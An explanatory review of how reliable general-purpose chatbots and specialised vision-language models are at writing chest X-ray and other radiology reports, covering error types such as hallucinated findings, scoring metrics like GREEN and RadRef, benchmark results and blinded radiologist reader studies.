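# General-purpose chatbots and specialised models for describing medical images: how reliable each is and how each goes wrong

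## The two kinds of model and what a medical image description contains

Two kinds of artificial intelligence model can now take a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and describe it in ordinary medical prose. A general-purpose chatbot is a commercial model that accepts text and images on any subject and was not built for medical images. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A specialised model is trained on medical images and their accompanying text, either exclusively or after more general training. Researchers have compared the two kinds many times and disagree about which is more reliable, partly because they compared different things and scored them differently.

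Most of the research concerns chest X-rays, which are among the most common diagnostic images in the world. Hospitals have released them in bulk, along with the radiologists' reports. MIMIC-CXR, a collection from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, appears throughout the literature. It holds 377,110 images and 227,835 reports, according to Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*.

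### The parts of a report

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, write reports with a fairly standard structure. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests that a report include the relevant clinical information, the findings, anything that limited the examination, a comparison with earlier images where they exist, and an impression. The findings describe what the radiologist can see, including where it is and how large it is. The impression explains what the findings mean, giving a specific diagnosis if possible or a list of candidates if not, along with any further test that would help settle the diagnosis.

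Reports also record findings that are absent. A sample in *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide that American radiology societies review, contains the line "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion". A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around the lung, and a pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. Radiologists call such a line a relevant negative, and knowing that neither condition is present is useful when a patient is breathless. The guide adds that when a report does not mention a part of the body that the examination covered, the radiologist usually looked and found nothing wrong. Readers therefore assume that any part left out is normal, which makes it dangerous for a report to omit an abnormality.

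Descriptions vary widely in how much of this they include. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists' reports from the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital had a median length of five words. Google's MedGemma, one of the AI models in the study, wrote a median of 275 words about the same X-rays. A longer report has more room for both important findings and mistakes.

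### How a fluent description goes wrong

Take an invented case. A 68-year-old comes to hospital with a cough and some breathlessness, and has never had a chest X-ray before. The radiologist writes:

> Findings: Nodule of about 15 mm in the left upper lung. Small right pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. Impression: Indeterminate left lung nodule, CT advised. Small right effusion. No earlier films for comparison.

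A model, given the same film, produces this:

> Findings: The heart is mildly enlarged, with mild pulmonary oedema. Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged from the previous examination. No pneumothorax. Impression: Appearances in keeping with congestive heart failure.

The second text reads at least as well as the first, but it contains five kinds of error. It fabricates two findings, the enlarged heart and the oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), and omits the nodule, which might be a cancer. It puts the effusion on the wrong side and gives the wrong severity. The word "unchanged" implies a comparison, but no previous examination exists. Because an enlarged heart, oedema and an effusion together suggest heart failure, a doctor who reads only the text would find it coherent and see no reason to order the CT scan.

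These five faults make up most of a list that researchers have used for several years. *ReXErr* (2024) and *FineRadScore* (2024) both set out six categories of error: false finding, omitted finding, wrong location, wrong severity, a comparison that the reference report does not contain, and failure to mention a change since an earlier study. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses finer categories. It counts false and missing findings separately, then checks each real finding that the model reported for eight kinds of flaw, including wrong measurements, misplaced certainty, and reading too much or too little into an appearance.

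An error's category alone does not show how much harm it could do. Baharoon and colleagues treat naming the wrong lung as a significant error, but writing "apical" for "lateral" within one lobe as negligible. Similarly, writing "small" for "large" matters more than writing "small" for "tiny", which is negligible. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 but may need action at 25, so how serious it is to omit it depends on the patient. The severity of invented comparisons is harder to judge. When the rest of the statement is correct, *FineRadScore* groups them with errors that would not change how doctors manage the patient. That seems right for a healed rib fracture but too lenient for a lung nodule, where the word "stable" may persuade a doctor not to investigate.

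Radiologists do not fully agree on such judgements either. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), a study of a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, a second radiologist repeated the first one's grading of how risky the generated reports were. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.446, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some reports missed masses, nodules or opacities, or placed findings on the wrong side or in the wrong region. A small number included findings with no support in the reference report.

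### How a vision-language model writes

Chatbots and most specialised models share one basic design, the vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes text. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. An image encoder, typically a network that cuts the picture into small patches, converts the image into a series of lists of numbers, each summarising some of what is visible. A small connecting network, the adapter, then translates those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. These "visual words" go into the language model's input ahead of the written instruction. The language model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word). The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the report is complete.

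The probability of a whole report is therefore a long product:

P(report) = P(word 1 | image, instruction) × P(word 2 | image, instruction, word 1) × P(word 3 | image, instruction, words 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor includes the image, and every factor after the first also includes the words already written. The prediction can depend mainly on either one. The procedure has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the image.

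A model trained on hundreds of thousands of reports learns what films look like, but it also learns how radiologists write, including which findings tend to appear together. It can therefore report a finding because the wording is likely, even when the image doesn't show it. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart and pulmonary oedema, which reports often mention together because both accompany heart failure. Once "enlarged" is in the text, oedema becomes a probable continuation even where the lungs are clear. In the invented draft above, one false statement about the heart leads to several sentences that would have been reasonable if it had been true.

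Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the image loses influence as a report goes on by running 100 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR through LLaVA-Rad, a model that writes findings for such images. At each word they measured attention, the weights that set how much the model draws on each part of its input. They took the highest attention to the image tokens in each layer of the network and averaged these values across layers. Over the course of a report, attention to the image fell markedly while attention to the text rose. Some of that fall is probably arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one and the growing text takes a share of them. Srivastava and colleagues only hypothesise that declining attention to the image leads to invented findings.

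Their remedy indirectly supports it. They have the model write each section of the report separately, so that earlier sections cannot influence later ones, and they compute the probabilities for each next word twice, once with the full film and once with the relevant region blacked out. The program then favours words whose probability depends on seeing the region. In the version they tested, each candidate's score is the square of its probability with the region visible, divided by its probability with the region hidden. Suppose that after "the lungs are" the model gives "congested" a probability of 0.40 whether or not the lungs are visible, and gives "clear" 0.30 with the lungs visible and 0.10 with them hidden. Ordinary decoding picks "congested", but this method picks "clear" because it scores "clear" at 0.90 and "congested" at 0.40. Reports written this way scored better than those from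 the comparison models on measures of both clinical content and wording. However, the blacked-out regions came from radiologists' eye movements and hand-drawn outlines on those same films, which would not be available for a new patient's film.

Of the errors in the invented draft, the false comparisons have the clearest cause and the most direct fix. Radiologists write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam" when they have an earlier film to compare with. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that a model trained on those reports without the earlier films learns to reproduce the phrases anyway. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) described the fault as common to the systems of the time. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology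 Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of one model's reports referred to earlier reports that the model had never received. Deleting such sentences from the training reports and retraining the model cut the false references by 99.8%, but also lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%.

The same 2023 study found a pattern that is harder to remove: the more often a disease appeared in the training data, the more often the model was right when it reported that disease. The model has therefore had little training in recognising rare conditions, and its positive reports of them deserve less trust.

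The wording of an answer shows none of this. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* that supported and unsupported phrases appear side by side in one fluent answer, so a single reliability score for the whole answer cannot locate the unsupported ones. They add that a hallucinated phrase, meaning one the image does not support, can stay confident and stable when the model generates its answer again. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is therefore a poor check, because an error that comes from the model's habits of wording can recur in the second answer.

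### How developers make a specialised model

Developers of specialised models address these weaknesses mainly through training data. Two recent systems built for radiology reports do this in quite different ways.

Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 1.5 covers plain X-rays of the chest, limbs, spine, abdomen and pelvis, as well as mammograms. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, divide its training into three stages. The first adapts an existing language model to the vocabulary and conventions of radiology reports. The second trains the image encoder by matching about six million images and reports. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, explain that this kind of training makes the numbers representing an image more similar to those for its own report and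 less similar to those for other reports.

If the mismatched pairs are too easy, an encoder can learn to tell a knee film from a chest report without learning anything about disease. Harrison.ai therefore adds hard negatives, which are wrong descriptions that closely resemble the right one. For example, a film with a small right pleural effusion could be paired with "small left pleural effusion", which is wrong only about the side. The training starts with easy contrasts and moves to harder ones as the encoder improves.

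In the third stage the model learns to answer questions about real cases, such as what a finding looks like, whether it is present, where it is, and how the film compares with an earlier one. The developers over-represent rare conditions at this stage to counter the frequency problem. In total, the training used about 6.5 million studies and about 18 million constructed conversations. When the finished model writes, it also uses an in-house variant of the contrast method described above. The company withholds the internal architecture and the exact training pipeline, so outsiders can test the results but cannot determine which part of the design or training produced them.

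AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, takes in a single frontal chest X-ray. Its distinctive feature is an intermediate step between image and text, which Lim and colleagues describe in the supplement to their study. The encoder marks regions that may be abnormal, sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and passes the results to the language model, which writes the report. The system is small by current standards, with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but it was trained on about 14 million chest X-rays with reports, from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. The encoder was trained on eight million of those pairs.

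Giving the language model an explicit list of findings, rather than visual words alone, should make it less likely to write unsupported statements. But the report is probably also more likely to omit an abnormality that fits none of the 61 categories. Marking a region doesn't prove that the finding is real. Zou and colleagues note that a system that links phrases to places can pick an anatomically plausible location for a statement the image doesn't support. Harrison.Rad accepts earlier films and clinical notes, so it can make genuine comparisons, while AIRead has nothing to compare with. In blinded studies, radiologists rated reports from AIRead and an earlier version of Harrison.Rad highly, but neither developer has clearance to sell its model for clinical use.

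### Two meanings of "specialised"

Harrison.Rad and AIRead are report-writing models, trained mainly to draft radiology reports. Many other systems labelled "medical" or "specialised" are broad medical models, which developers adapt to many types of image and question. The table draws on descriptions by Mall and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues.

| Model (developer) | Kind | Images it handles | Training material for X-rays |
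|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 (Harrison.ai) | Report-writing | Plain X-rays of most of the body, mammograms | About 6.5 million studies |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | Report-writing | Frontal chest X-rays | About 14 million chest films with reports |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | Report-writing | Chest X-rays, with side views and earlier films | About 510,000 image-report pairs |
| MedGemma (Google) | Broad medical | X-ray, CT, MRI, pathology, skin, eye | Mainly MIMIC-CXR for chest reports |
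| Lingshu (Alibaba) | Broad medical | X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, skin, eye | 13% of 2.55 million training items |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | Broad medical | Chest X-ray, CT, skin | About 122,000 chest films with reports |

AIRead's developers had more than a hundred times as many chest films with reports as MedVersa's. Lingshu's data includes roughly 330,000 X-ray items, some of which may not be reports. LLaVA-Med, an older broad medical model that still appears in many tests, learned, according to Matsuo and colleagues, from figures and captions in published papers and from practice dialogues that GPT-4 generated. A journal caption makes one point about one picture and rarely describes the whole film or lists what is absent, so it is weak preparation for writing a report. A study that compares "specialised models" with chatbots can favour either group, depending on which of these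 systems it includes.

Broad medical models are also closely related to general-purpose ones, because developers usually make them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. MedGemma is Google's general model Gemma 3 with additional medical training and an image encoder that Google tuned on millions of medical image-text pairs. Comparing MedGemma with a Gemma 3 of the same size therefore isolates the effect of medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), written by MedGemma's developers, makes this comparison for the smaller MedGemma on two sets of chest films from sources outside its medical training. MedGemma scored 15.5 and 18.1 points higher, out of 100, at classifying findings. Comparisons with commercial chatbots can't isolate the effect of medical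 training in this way, because the chatbots are generally far larger and a gap in either direction could also reflect size.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

A study scores descriptions against a reference standard, which it treats as the truth. This may be a radiologist's report, an expert panel's verdict, a biopsy, or a more detailed scan. Lim and colleagues used CT scans that 478 patients had on the same day as their chest X-rays. CT showed a pneumothorax in nine patients, and the radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned it in seven of those nine. Omissions lower sensitivity, which is the share of patients with a finding whose reports mention it, here 7 of 9, or 78%. Fabrications lower specificity, which is the share of patients without the finding whose reports do not claim it, here 468 of 469, or 99.8%.

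Neither number is enough to judge a model alone. A model that never reported a pneumothorax would have had a specificity of 100% in this group and been right about 469 of the 478 patients, but it would have missed all nine who had one. With so few cases, the sensitivity estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' sensitivity runs from 40% to 97%.

The choice of reference standard can affect the result as much as the choice of model. CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 patients, and the radiologists' reports on the plain films mentioned it in none. That 0% is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, because such fluid is often not visible on a plain film. Lim and colleagues give the same warning for several other conditions. Using a radiologist's report as the reference standard distorts the result in the opposite direction. Baharoon and colleagues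 count as false any abnormal finding that the reference report lacks. If the radiologist overlooked a real nodule, or left it out of a five-word report, a model that describes the nodule correctly is penalised for fabricating it.

Sensitivity and specificity of this kind also measure only whether a finding is correctly reported as present or absent. The pleural effusion in the invented draft therefore counts as correct, even though the draft put the fluid on the wrong side, overstated the amount and called it unchanged. Someone has to read the sentences to catch errors like these, and in the study by Lim and colleagues, three chest radiologists read every report.

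## Automatic scoring of generated reports against radiologists' reports

Radiologists need a lot of time to read every generated sentence, so most comparisons use software instead. A program computes how closely the model's report agrees with the radiologist's report on the same film. There are several ways to compute this, and the choice often determines which model ranks highest.

### From matching words to counting errors

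BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures what share of the words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, multiplies the two shares and takes the square root, with a penalty for texts that are too short. If the radiologist wrote "small right pleural effusion" and the model writes "small left pleural effusion", three of the four words and one of the three pairs match, so the score is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. "Minor fluid at the right base" gives the correct side but scores 0, because it shares only one word and no pairs with the reference.

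Label-based scoring ignores wording. A program such as CheXbert reads both reports and ticks off which findings from a fixed list each one asserts. Precision is the share of the model's findings that the reference also contains, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that the model reports (the same thing as sensitivity). F1 combines them and is low if either is low. In the invented case of the 68-year-old, the radiologist reported a nodule and an effusion, while the model reported an effusion, an enlarged heart and oedema. If all four are on the list, there is one match, two extras and one miss:

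- precision = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33
- recall = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50
- F1 = 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.40

Labels lose details such as the side of an effusion. RadGraph, a trained network, keeps more of them by extracting entities (body parts and observations) from a report, along with the relations between them, such as "located at" or "suggestive of". The score is an F1 over the entities and relations shared by the two reports. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses of this score. It gives "the liver appears enlarged" no credit against "hepatomegaly is present", which means the same thing, and longer texts have more chances to overlap with the reference. When they prompted Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, to write at length about chest X-rays, its RadGraph score rose from 11.8 to 18.8 out of 100, but its score from a language model that checked the findings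 one by one fell from 16.8 to 15.1.

The newest metrics use a language model to compare the generated report with the radiologist's. In GREEN, the model lists the findings on which the two reports agree and counts clinically significant errors in six categories. The score is the number of matching findings divided by the total of matching findings and significant errors, so five matches and one error give 0.83. In FineRadScore, the model goes through the generated report line by line, writes the corrections needed to match the radiologist's report, and rates how serious each error is.

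In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) tested how well many of these metrics agree with radiologists. They used ReXVal, a set of 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists had counted the errors. For every pair of reports on the same study, they checked whether the metric ranked the report with fewer errors higher. They left out pairs that the metric scored equally, so guessing would be right half the time.

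| Metric | What it compares | Agreement with radiologists, false and missed findings together | Agreement, missed findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Word sequences | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| CheXbert F1 | Labels | 59.3% | 63.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | Entities and relations | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GREEN | Errors, by language model | 73.9% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | Errors weighted by importance, by language model | 76.9% | 68.7% |

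BLEU does no better than chance, and neither does RadGraph on missed findings. Even the best metric in the table gets nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong. The test is also a little artificial, because the candidates were real reports on other patients, and machine-written reports may contain different kinds of errors.

Disagreement among radiologists limits how closely any metric can match them. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed each of 300 CT reports with planted errors. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Tau is 1 when two people put the reports in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. A result such as "free of significant error" therefore depends on which errors a radiologist considers significant, and competent radiologists differ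 on this.

### The ReXrank Challenge

The best-known contest of this kind ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, tested 24 models on 10,000 private chest X-ray studies from 67 medical institutions in the United States. Because the studies were private, developers could not have trained on them, as they might have with public collections. Each model wrote the findings section of the report, which was scored with eight metrics.

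Harvard's MedVersa and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 tied for first on FineRadScore after rounding. MedVersa's developers include several of the contest's organisers. A model can score well on average by reporting normal films well, even if it does poorly on abnormal ones. On normal films, 91.95% of MAIRA-2's reports had no significant error. On abnormal films, the best model was MedVersa, with 43.32%, and only 11.70% of its reports on those films were free of any error that the scoring classed as actionable.

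The models' ranking also varied between hospitals. Among the 30 sites that Zhang and colleagues compared, MedVersa ranked first at several and 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. They suggest that this reflects differences in patients, imaging protocols or reporting style. Chance probably contributes too. On the full set, 19 of the 24 models had FineRadScores between 0.450 and 0.475 (the contest inverts the score so that higher is better), and gaps that small can easily reverse in a sample of a few hundred films.

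OpenAI's GPT-4V was the only general-purpose chatbot included. It dates from 2023 and is now of historical interest, but its results show how much a model's rank depends on the metric. On the same 10,000 reports, it ranked 23rd of 24 by BLEU, 22nd by FineRadScore, 17th by RadGraph and tenth by GREEN. CheXagent, a specialised chest X-ray model, ranked lower by GREEN (23rd) than by FineRadScore (15th). Both of these metrics use a language model to look for clinical errors, so even newer metrics of the same kind can disagree.

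GPT-4V's good results on GREEN did not carry over to every collection either. It ranked 12th on IU-Xray, a public set from Indiana, and 22nd on MIMIC-CXR. This is probably because GREEN gives credit for correct normal statements, which are easy to supply when most films are normal. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of weakness with one stock report, submitted for every patient without looking at any film. On the Indiana films, the stock report scored 0.649 on GREEN, level with MedGemma and above MAIRA-2 at 0.597. On MIMIC-CXR, whose hospital patients have more abnormalities, it scored 0.188, below both models. On an F1 that gives each finding equal weight, however rare, the stock report scored only 0.040 on the Indiana films, against 0.280 for MAIRA-2.

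Corbière and colleagues used a similar baseline, a fixed template that describes every image as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report, compared with 2.28 for MAIRA-2 and 2.08 for CheXagent-2, the best of ten models. Across three chest X-ray collections, only 6 of 30 results were statistically better than the template. Published scores are therefore hard to interpret without the score of such a template on the same images.

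Scores can also depend on how a research group runs the metric. In their ReXrank table, Zhang and colleagues report a GREEN score of 0.194 for MAIRA-2 on the Indiana collection, which is second from last and less than a third of the score Seibold and colleagues obtained. MAIRA-2 ranked third on FineRadScore in the same table, so the lower GREEN score may be due to an error in set-up or transcription.

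### Current chatbots against medical models

ClinFusion, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, is a broad medical model that handles 2D images and CT volumes. Its developers compared it with three commercial chatbots and several other medical models on four public collections, using a metric they devised. A language model extracts the reason for the examination and the body parts covered from the radiologist's report. The model under test receives these details with the image and writes its own report. GPT-4.1 then sorts the abnormalities in the two reports into matched, missed and hallucinated. An abnormality counts as hallucinated if the radiologist's report calls the area normal or doesn't mention the abnormality. The table gives the resulting F1 scores out of 100.

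| Model | CheXpert Plus (200 chest X-ray studies) | IU-Xray (296 chest X-ray studies) | AMOS-MM (400 abdominal CTs) | CT-RATE (3,039 chest CTs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.2 | 50.6 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.0 | 54.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 37.7 | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| ClinFusion-32B | 48.0 | 55.6 | 16.1 | 23.9 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 39.6 | 48.2 | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| Lingshu-32B | 22.8 | 41.3 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
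| MedGemma-27B | 22.5 | 40.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash beat Lingshu and MedGemma on all four collections and are roughly level with Hulu-Med, a larger project of the same kind. ClinFusion leads on three of the four. Every specialised model in the table is a broad medical model, so the results don't show how well models built specifically to write reports perform.

ClinFusion's own lead needs some discounting. Its training data drew on all four collections, so it had the chance to learn how the radiologists behind those reports write and what they tend to mention. (Six radiologists who ranked reports without knowing their source also preferred ClinFusion to Gemini 3 Flash.)

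The list of body parts is a bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues defend it by arguing that radiologists know why a patient came in, and that a model shouldn't lose marks for describing an area the reference never covered. But when they removed the reason for examination and the list, the F1 of ClinFusion's smaller version fell from 57.3 to 8.9 on IU-Xray. Extra statements about uncovered areas would lower only precision, but recall also fell, from 55.8 to 8.4, so the model stopped reporting abnormalities it had found when given the list. The model apparently uses the list to find abnormalities, and nobody in a hospital could supply it, because it comes from the report that the model is supposed to write.

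Harrison.ai's test of Harrison.Rad 1.5, a report-writing model, gives the chatbots a much worse result. Mall and colleagues built a mock version of the examination that British radiologists sit to qualify, using films from outside the model's training data. Each of its 16 papers has 25 abnormal X-rays, and a language model marks each answer out of five, mainly on the diagnosis. The company also ran a version of the system, Harrison.Rad 1.5+, that can consult the company's other models. Out of 125 marks, the median scores were:

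| Model | Median score | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 86.5 | 62.5% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 18.0 | 0% |

The company estimated the pass marks itself, and its own radiologists would have set them considerably lower. It also ran GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably lowered its score. Even so, the gap of about 30 marks between GPT-5.4 and the basic Harrison.Rad 1.5 is large.

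The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Asked to pick a diagnosis from four options, Harrison.Rad 1.5 was right 82.0% of the time, MedGemma-27B 79.3% and GPT-5.4 77.6%. GPT-5.4 was the best at naming the correct side of the body, with 88.2%. Choosing from a list is easier than finding an abnormality unprompted, and a model can answer some multiple-choice questions without the image. MedGemma, for example, nearly matched Harrison.Rad 1.5 at picking a diagnosis but scored 18 out of 125 when it had to produce the answer itself.

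Mall and colleagues also scored full chest X-ray reports on ReXGradient, the collection behind the ReXrank Challenge, but left the commercial chatbots out of that comparison. The ranking again depended on the metric. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ came eighth of nine on the company's automatic score, which matches extracted findings using a list of synonyms, but first when a language model judged the same reports. The company considers the second result more reliable because the first method works poorly with the structured layout of many of the reference reports. That is plausible, but the company also has an interest in preferring the metric that ranked its own model first.

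The chatbots in both comparisons already have successors, and the margins above may not hold for them. Corbière and colleagues used two of these newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as judges of reports, where both did about as well as an open model small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. That result is little evidence of how well they would read a film.

### Does the scoring reward house style?

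Zhang and colleagues concede that scoring against one radiologist's report assumes that report is the best possible one, and may penalise a different but equally valid one. Specialised models learn hospitals' phrasing from their training reports, but a chatbot that explains its findings in full sentences doesn't write that way. If the scores mostly measure similarity of phrasing, the specialised models' higher scores are very weak evidence that they are more reliable.

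The objection is largely right for the older metrics. A specialised model called MoERad-IU ranked first on BLEU on the Indiana films but 21st on MIMIC-CXR. In a starker example from Mall and colleagues, the reference for a neck X-ray was a long description of wear in the spine. MedGemma answered "Cervical spondylosis", the correct name for this wear, and scored 0 on both BLEU and RadGraph. The company's own metric has the same problem. When asked what had gone wrong with an oesophageal stent, Harrison.Rad 1.5 answered that it had slipped out of position and now lay across the top of the stomach. The metric marked this wrong because the reference said "migrated".

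On RadBench, a set of open questions that Harrison.ai wrote, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.9%, GPT-5.4 78.3% and Harrison.Rad 1.5 73.9%. The company suggests that format may also explain Claude's low score. Only 69 of the cases were still usable, and the company warns against ranking models on them. A simpler explanation is that the company limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, and allowed the other two chatbots 512. A model that begins with a heading and a description of the view could run out of room before reaching the diagnosis. The same limit may have lowered Claude's examination score.

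Still, style can't explain the whole gap. Phrasing doesn't affect the score when the question is whether a film is normal or abnormal, and on 1,053 questions of that type Harrison.Rad 1.5 was right 82.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 70.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 66.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%, with 50% expected from guessing. Some individual answers also clearly misread the image and would be wrong under any scoring method. On a wrist X-ray with a broken scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, GPT-5.4 and Gemini described a soft-tissue mass and Claude described a fracture of a different bone. The company chose that case to show off its own model, which named the fracture, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen.

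Better metrics can remove part of the problem. Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch system extracts the individual findings from both reports, matches them by meaning and grades each difference by clinical urgency. It treats routine normal statements as a matter of style, so it doesn't penalise a report for omitting them. It does penalise a missing negative finding that would answer the doctor's question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" in a patient with a suspected clot. Even with these allowances, models built specifically for chest X-rays still scored highest in the chest X-ray comparison.

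Like CRIMSON, RadMatch still penalises a model for reporting a real abnormality that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues estimated how much this could matter on two CT collections where every model scored worse than the all-normal template. Even the most favourable result would match the template only if 43% to 69% of the model's unsupported statements were in fact acceptable. That would be a remarkable rate of omission, even given that some radiologists' reports are very brief.

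### Scoring without a reference report

Reference-free metrics try to score a generated report without using the radiologist's report. Schwartz and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Comparing the two reports can't reveal a nodule that both the model and the radiologist missed. And when a hospital uses a model to draft reports, a warning about the draft would be most useful before the radiologist's version exists.

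The RadRef metric uses the film, the draft report and the reason for the examination. For each of 69 possible chest findings, it prompts MedGemma-27B with the film and two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. RadRef then averages the probability of "yes" to the first question with the probability of "no" to the second. If the model outputs "yes" to both, the average is near 0.5, which counts as uncertain. A second model generates five free-text descriptions of the film, and RadRef raises the estimate if most of them mention the finding.

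If the resulting estimate is *b*, a draft scores *b* − 0.75 for asserting the finding, 0.25 − *b* for denying it, and zero for not mentioning it. When *b* is 0.9, asserting the finding scores 0.15 and denying it scores −0.65. When *b* is 0.5, asserting or denying it scores −0.25, so a draft loses marks for confident statements about things the film leaves unclear. RadRef then gives more weight to findings that bear on the reason for the examination, and divides the total by the highest total possible for that film. Omitting a visible abnormality lowers the final score because the draft misses marks it could have received.

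On the ReXVal films, RadRef agreed with the radiologists on 73.1% of pairs, about the same as GREEN. For missed findings, it agreed on 70.2%, slightly better than anything in the table above. Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists annotate 100 newly generated reports. RadRef's ranking of these reports by omissions correlated with the radiologists' at a tau of 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists.

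All of this depends on MedGemma reading the film correctly, and MedGemma is one of the models whose reliability is in question. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced it with Lingshu, overall agreement fell from 73.1% to 68.6%. If MedGemma regularly misses a finding, it will also miss it when grading drafts, and the risk is greatest if MedGemma wrote those drafts.

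## Blinded reader studies and checks against CT

In a reader study, several radiologists judge reports on the same set of films by looking at the films themselves, usually without knowing who or what wrote each report. They don't have to rely on another model's reading or on a colleague's five-word summary. These studies tend to cover hundreds of films, while automatic scoring covers thousands, and few include a general-purpose chatbot.

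### Gemini against three specialised systems

The most direct comparison appeared in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in March 2026. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, and colleagues used 212 chest X-rays and readers at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital to compare a chatbot, Gemini 2.5, with three specialised systems. These were MAIRA-2, Harrison.Rad 1 (the predecessor of Harrison.Rad 1.5) and MedRAX, in which a language model uses separate tools to read the X-ray. Harrison.Rad 1 performed best, but most of the detailed figures come from its developer, Harrison.ai.

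Mall and colleagues report hallucination rates of 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, 10.8% for Gemini, 19.3% for MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX, or 12, 23, 41 and 114 reports out of 212. Gemini hallucinated much less often than two of the three specialised systems. It hallucinated in only eleven more reports than Harrison.Rad 1, and chance could account for some of that difference.

Yet the readers rarely preferred Gemini. They chose its report as the best of the four on 5.7% to 9.4% of films, depending on the reader, and Harrison.Rad 1's on 39.2% to 66.5%. Picking at random would give each system 25%.

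The definition of hallucination explains part of this. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an interview published by the Radiological Society of North America, Hong defines it as mentioning something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never took place. An omitted nodule doesn't count under that definition, and it is unclear how consistently a misread shadow would be counted. The rates therefore don't show that Gemini read the films better than MAIRA-2. Many of MAIRA-2's hallucinations may have been false comparisons with earlier scans, such as "unchanged".

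Harrison.Rad 1 hallucinated least in the same study but still missed about a third of the abnormalities. Seah, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5*, reports a sensitivity of 66.0% across 13 abnormalities and a specificity of 94.6%. Gemini may have missed more, which would explain why readers passed over its reports, but Harrison.ai's accounts don't give a comparable sensitivity figure for it.

The preference figures count only first choices, so a system whose report came second on every film would score zero. Readers seldom thought Gemini's report the best, but they may still have preferred it to MedRAX's on most films. Acceptability would be a better guide. Seah, in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, says that readers accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports and between 16% and 57% of those from Gemini and the two specialised systems, but he does not give a separate figure for Gemini.

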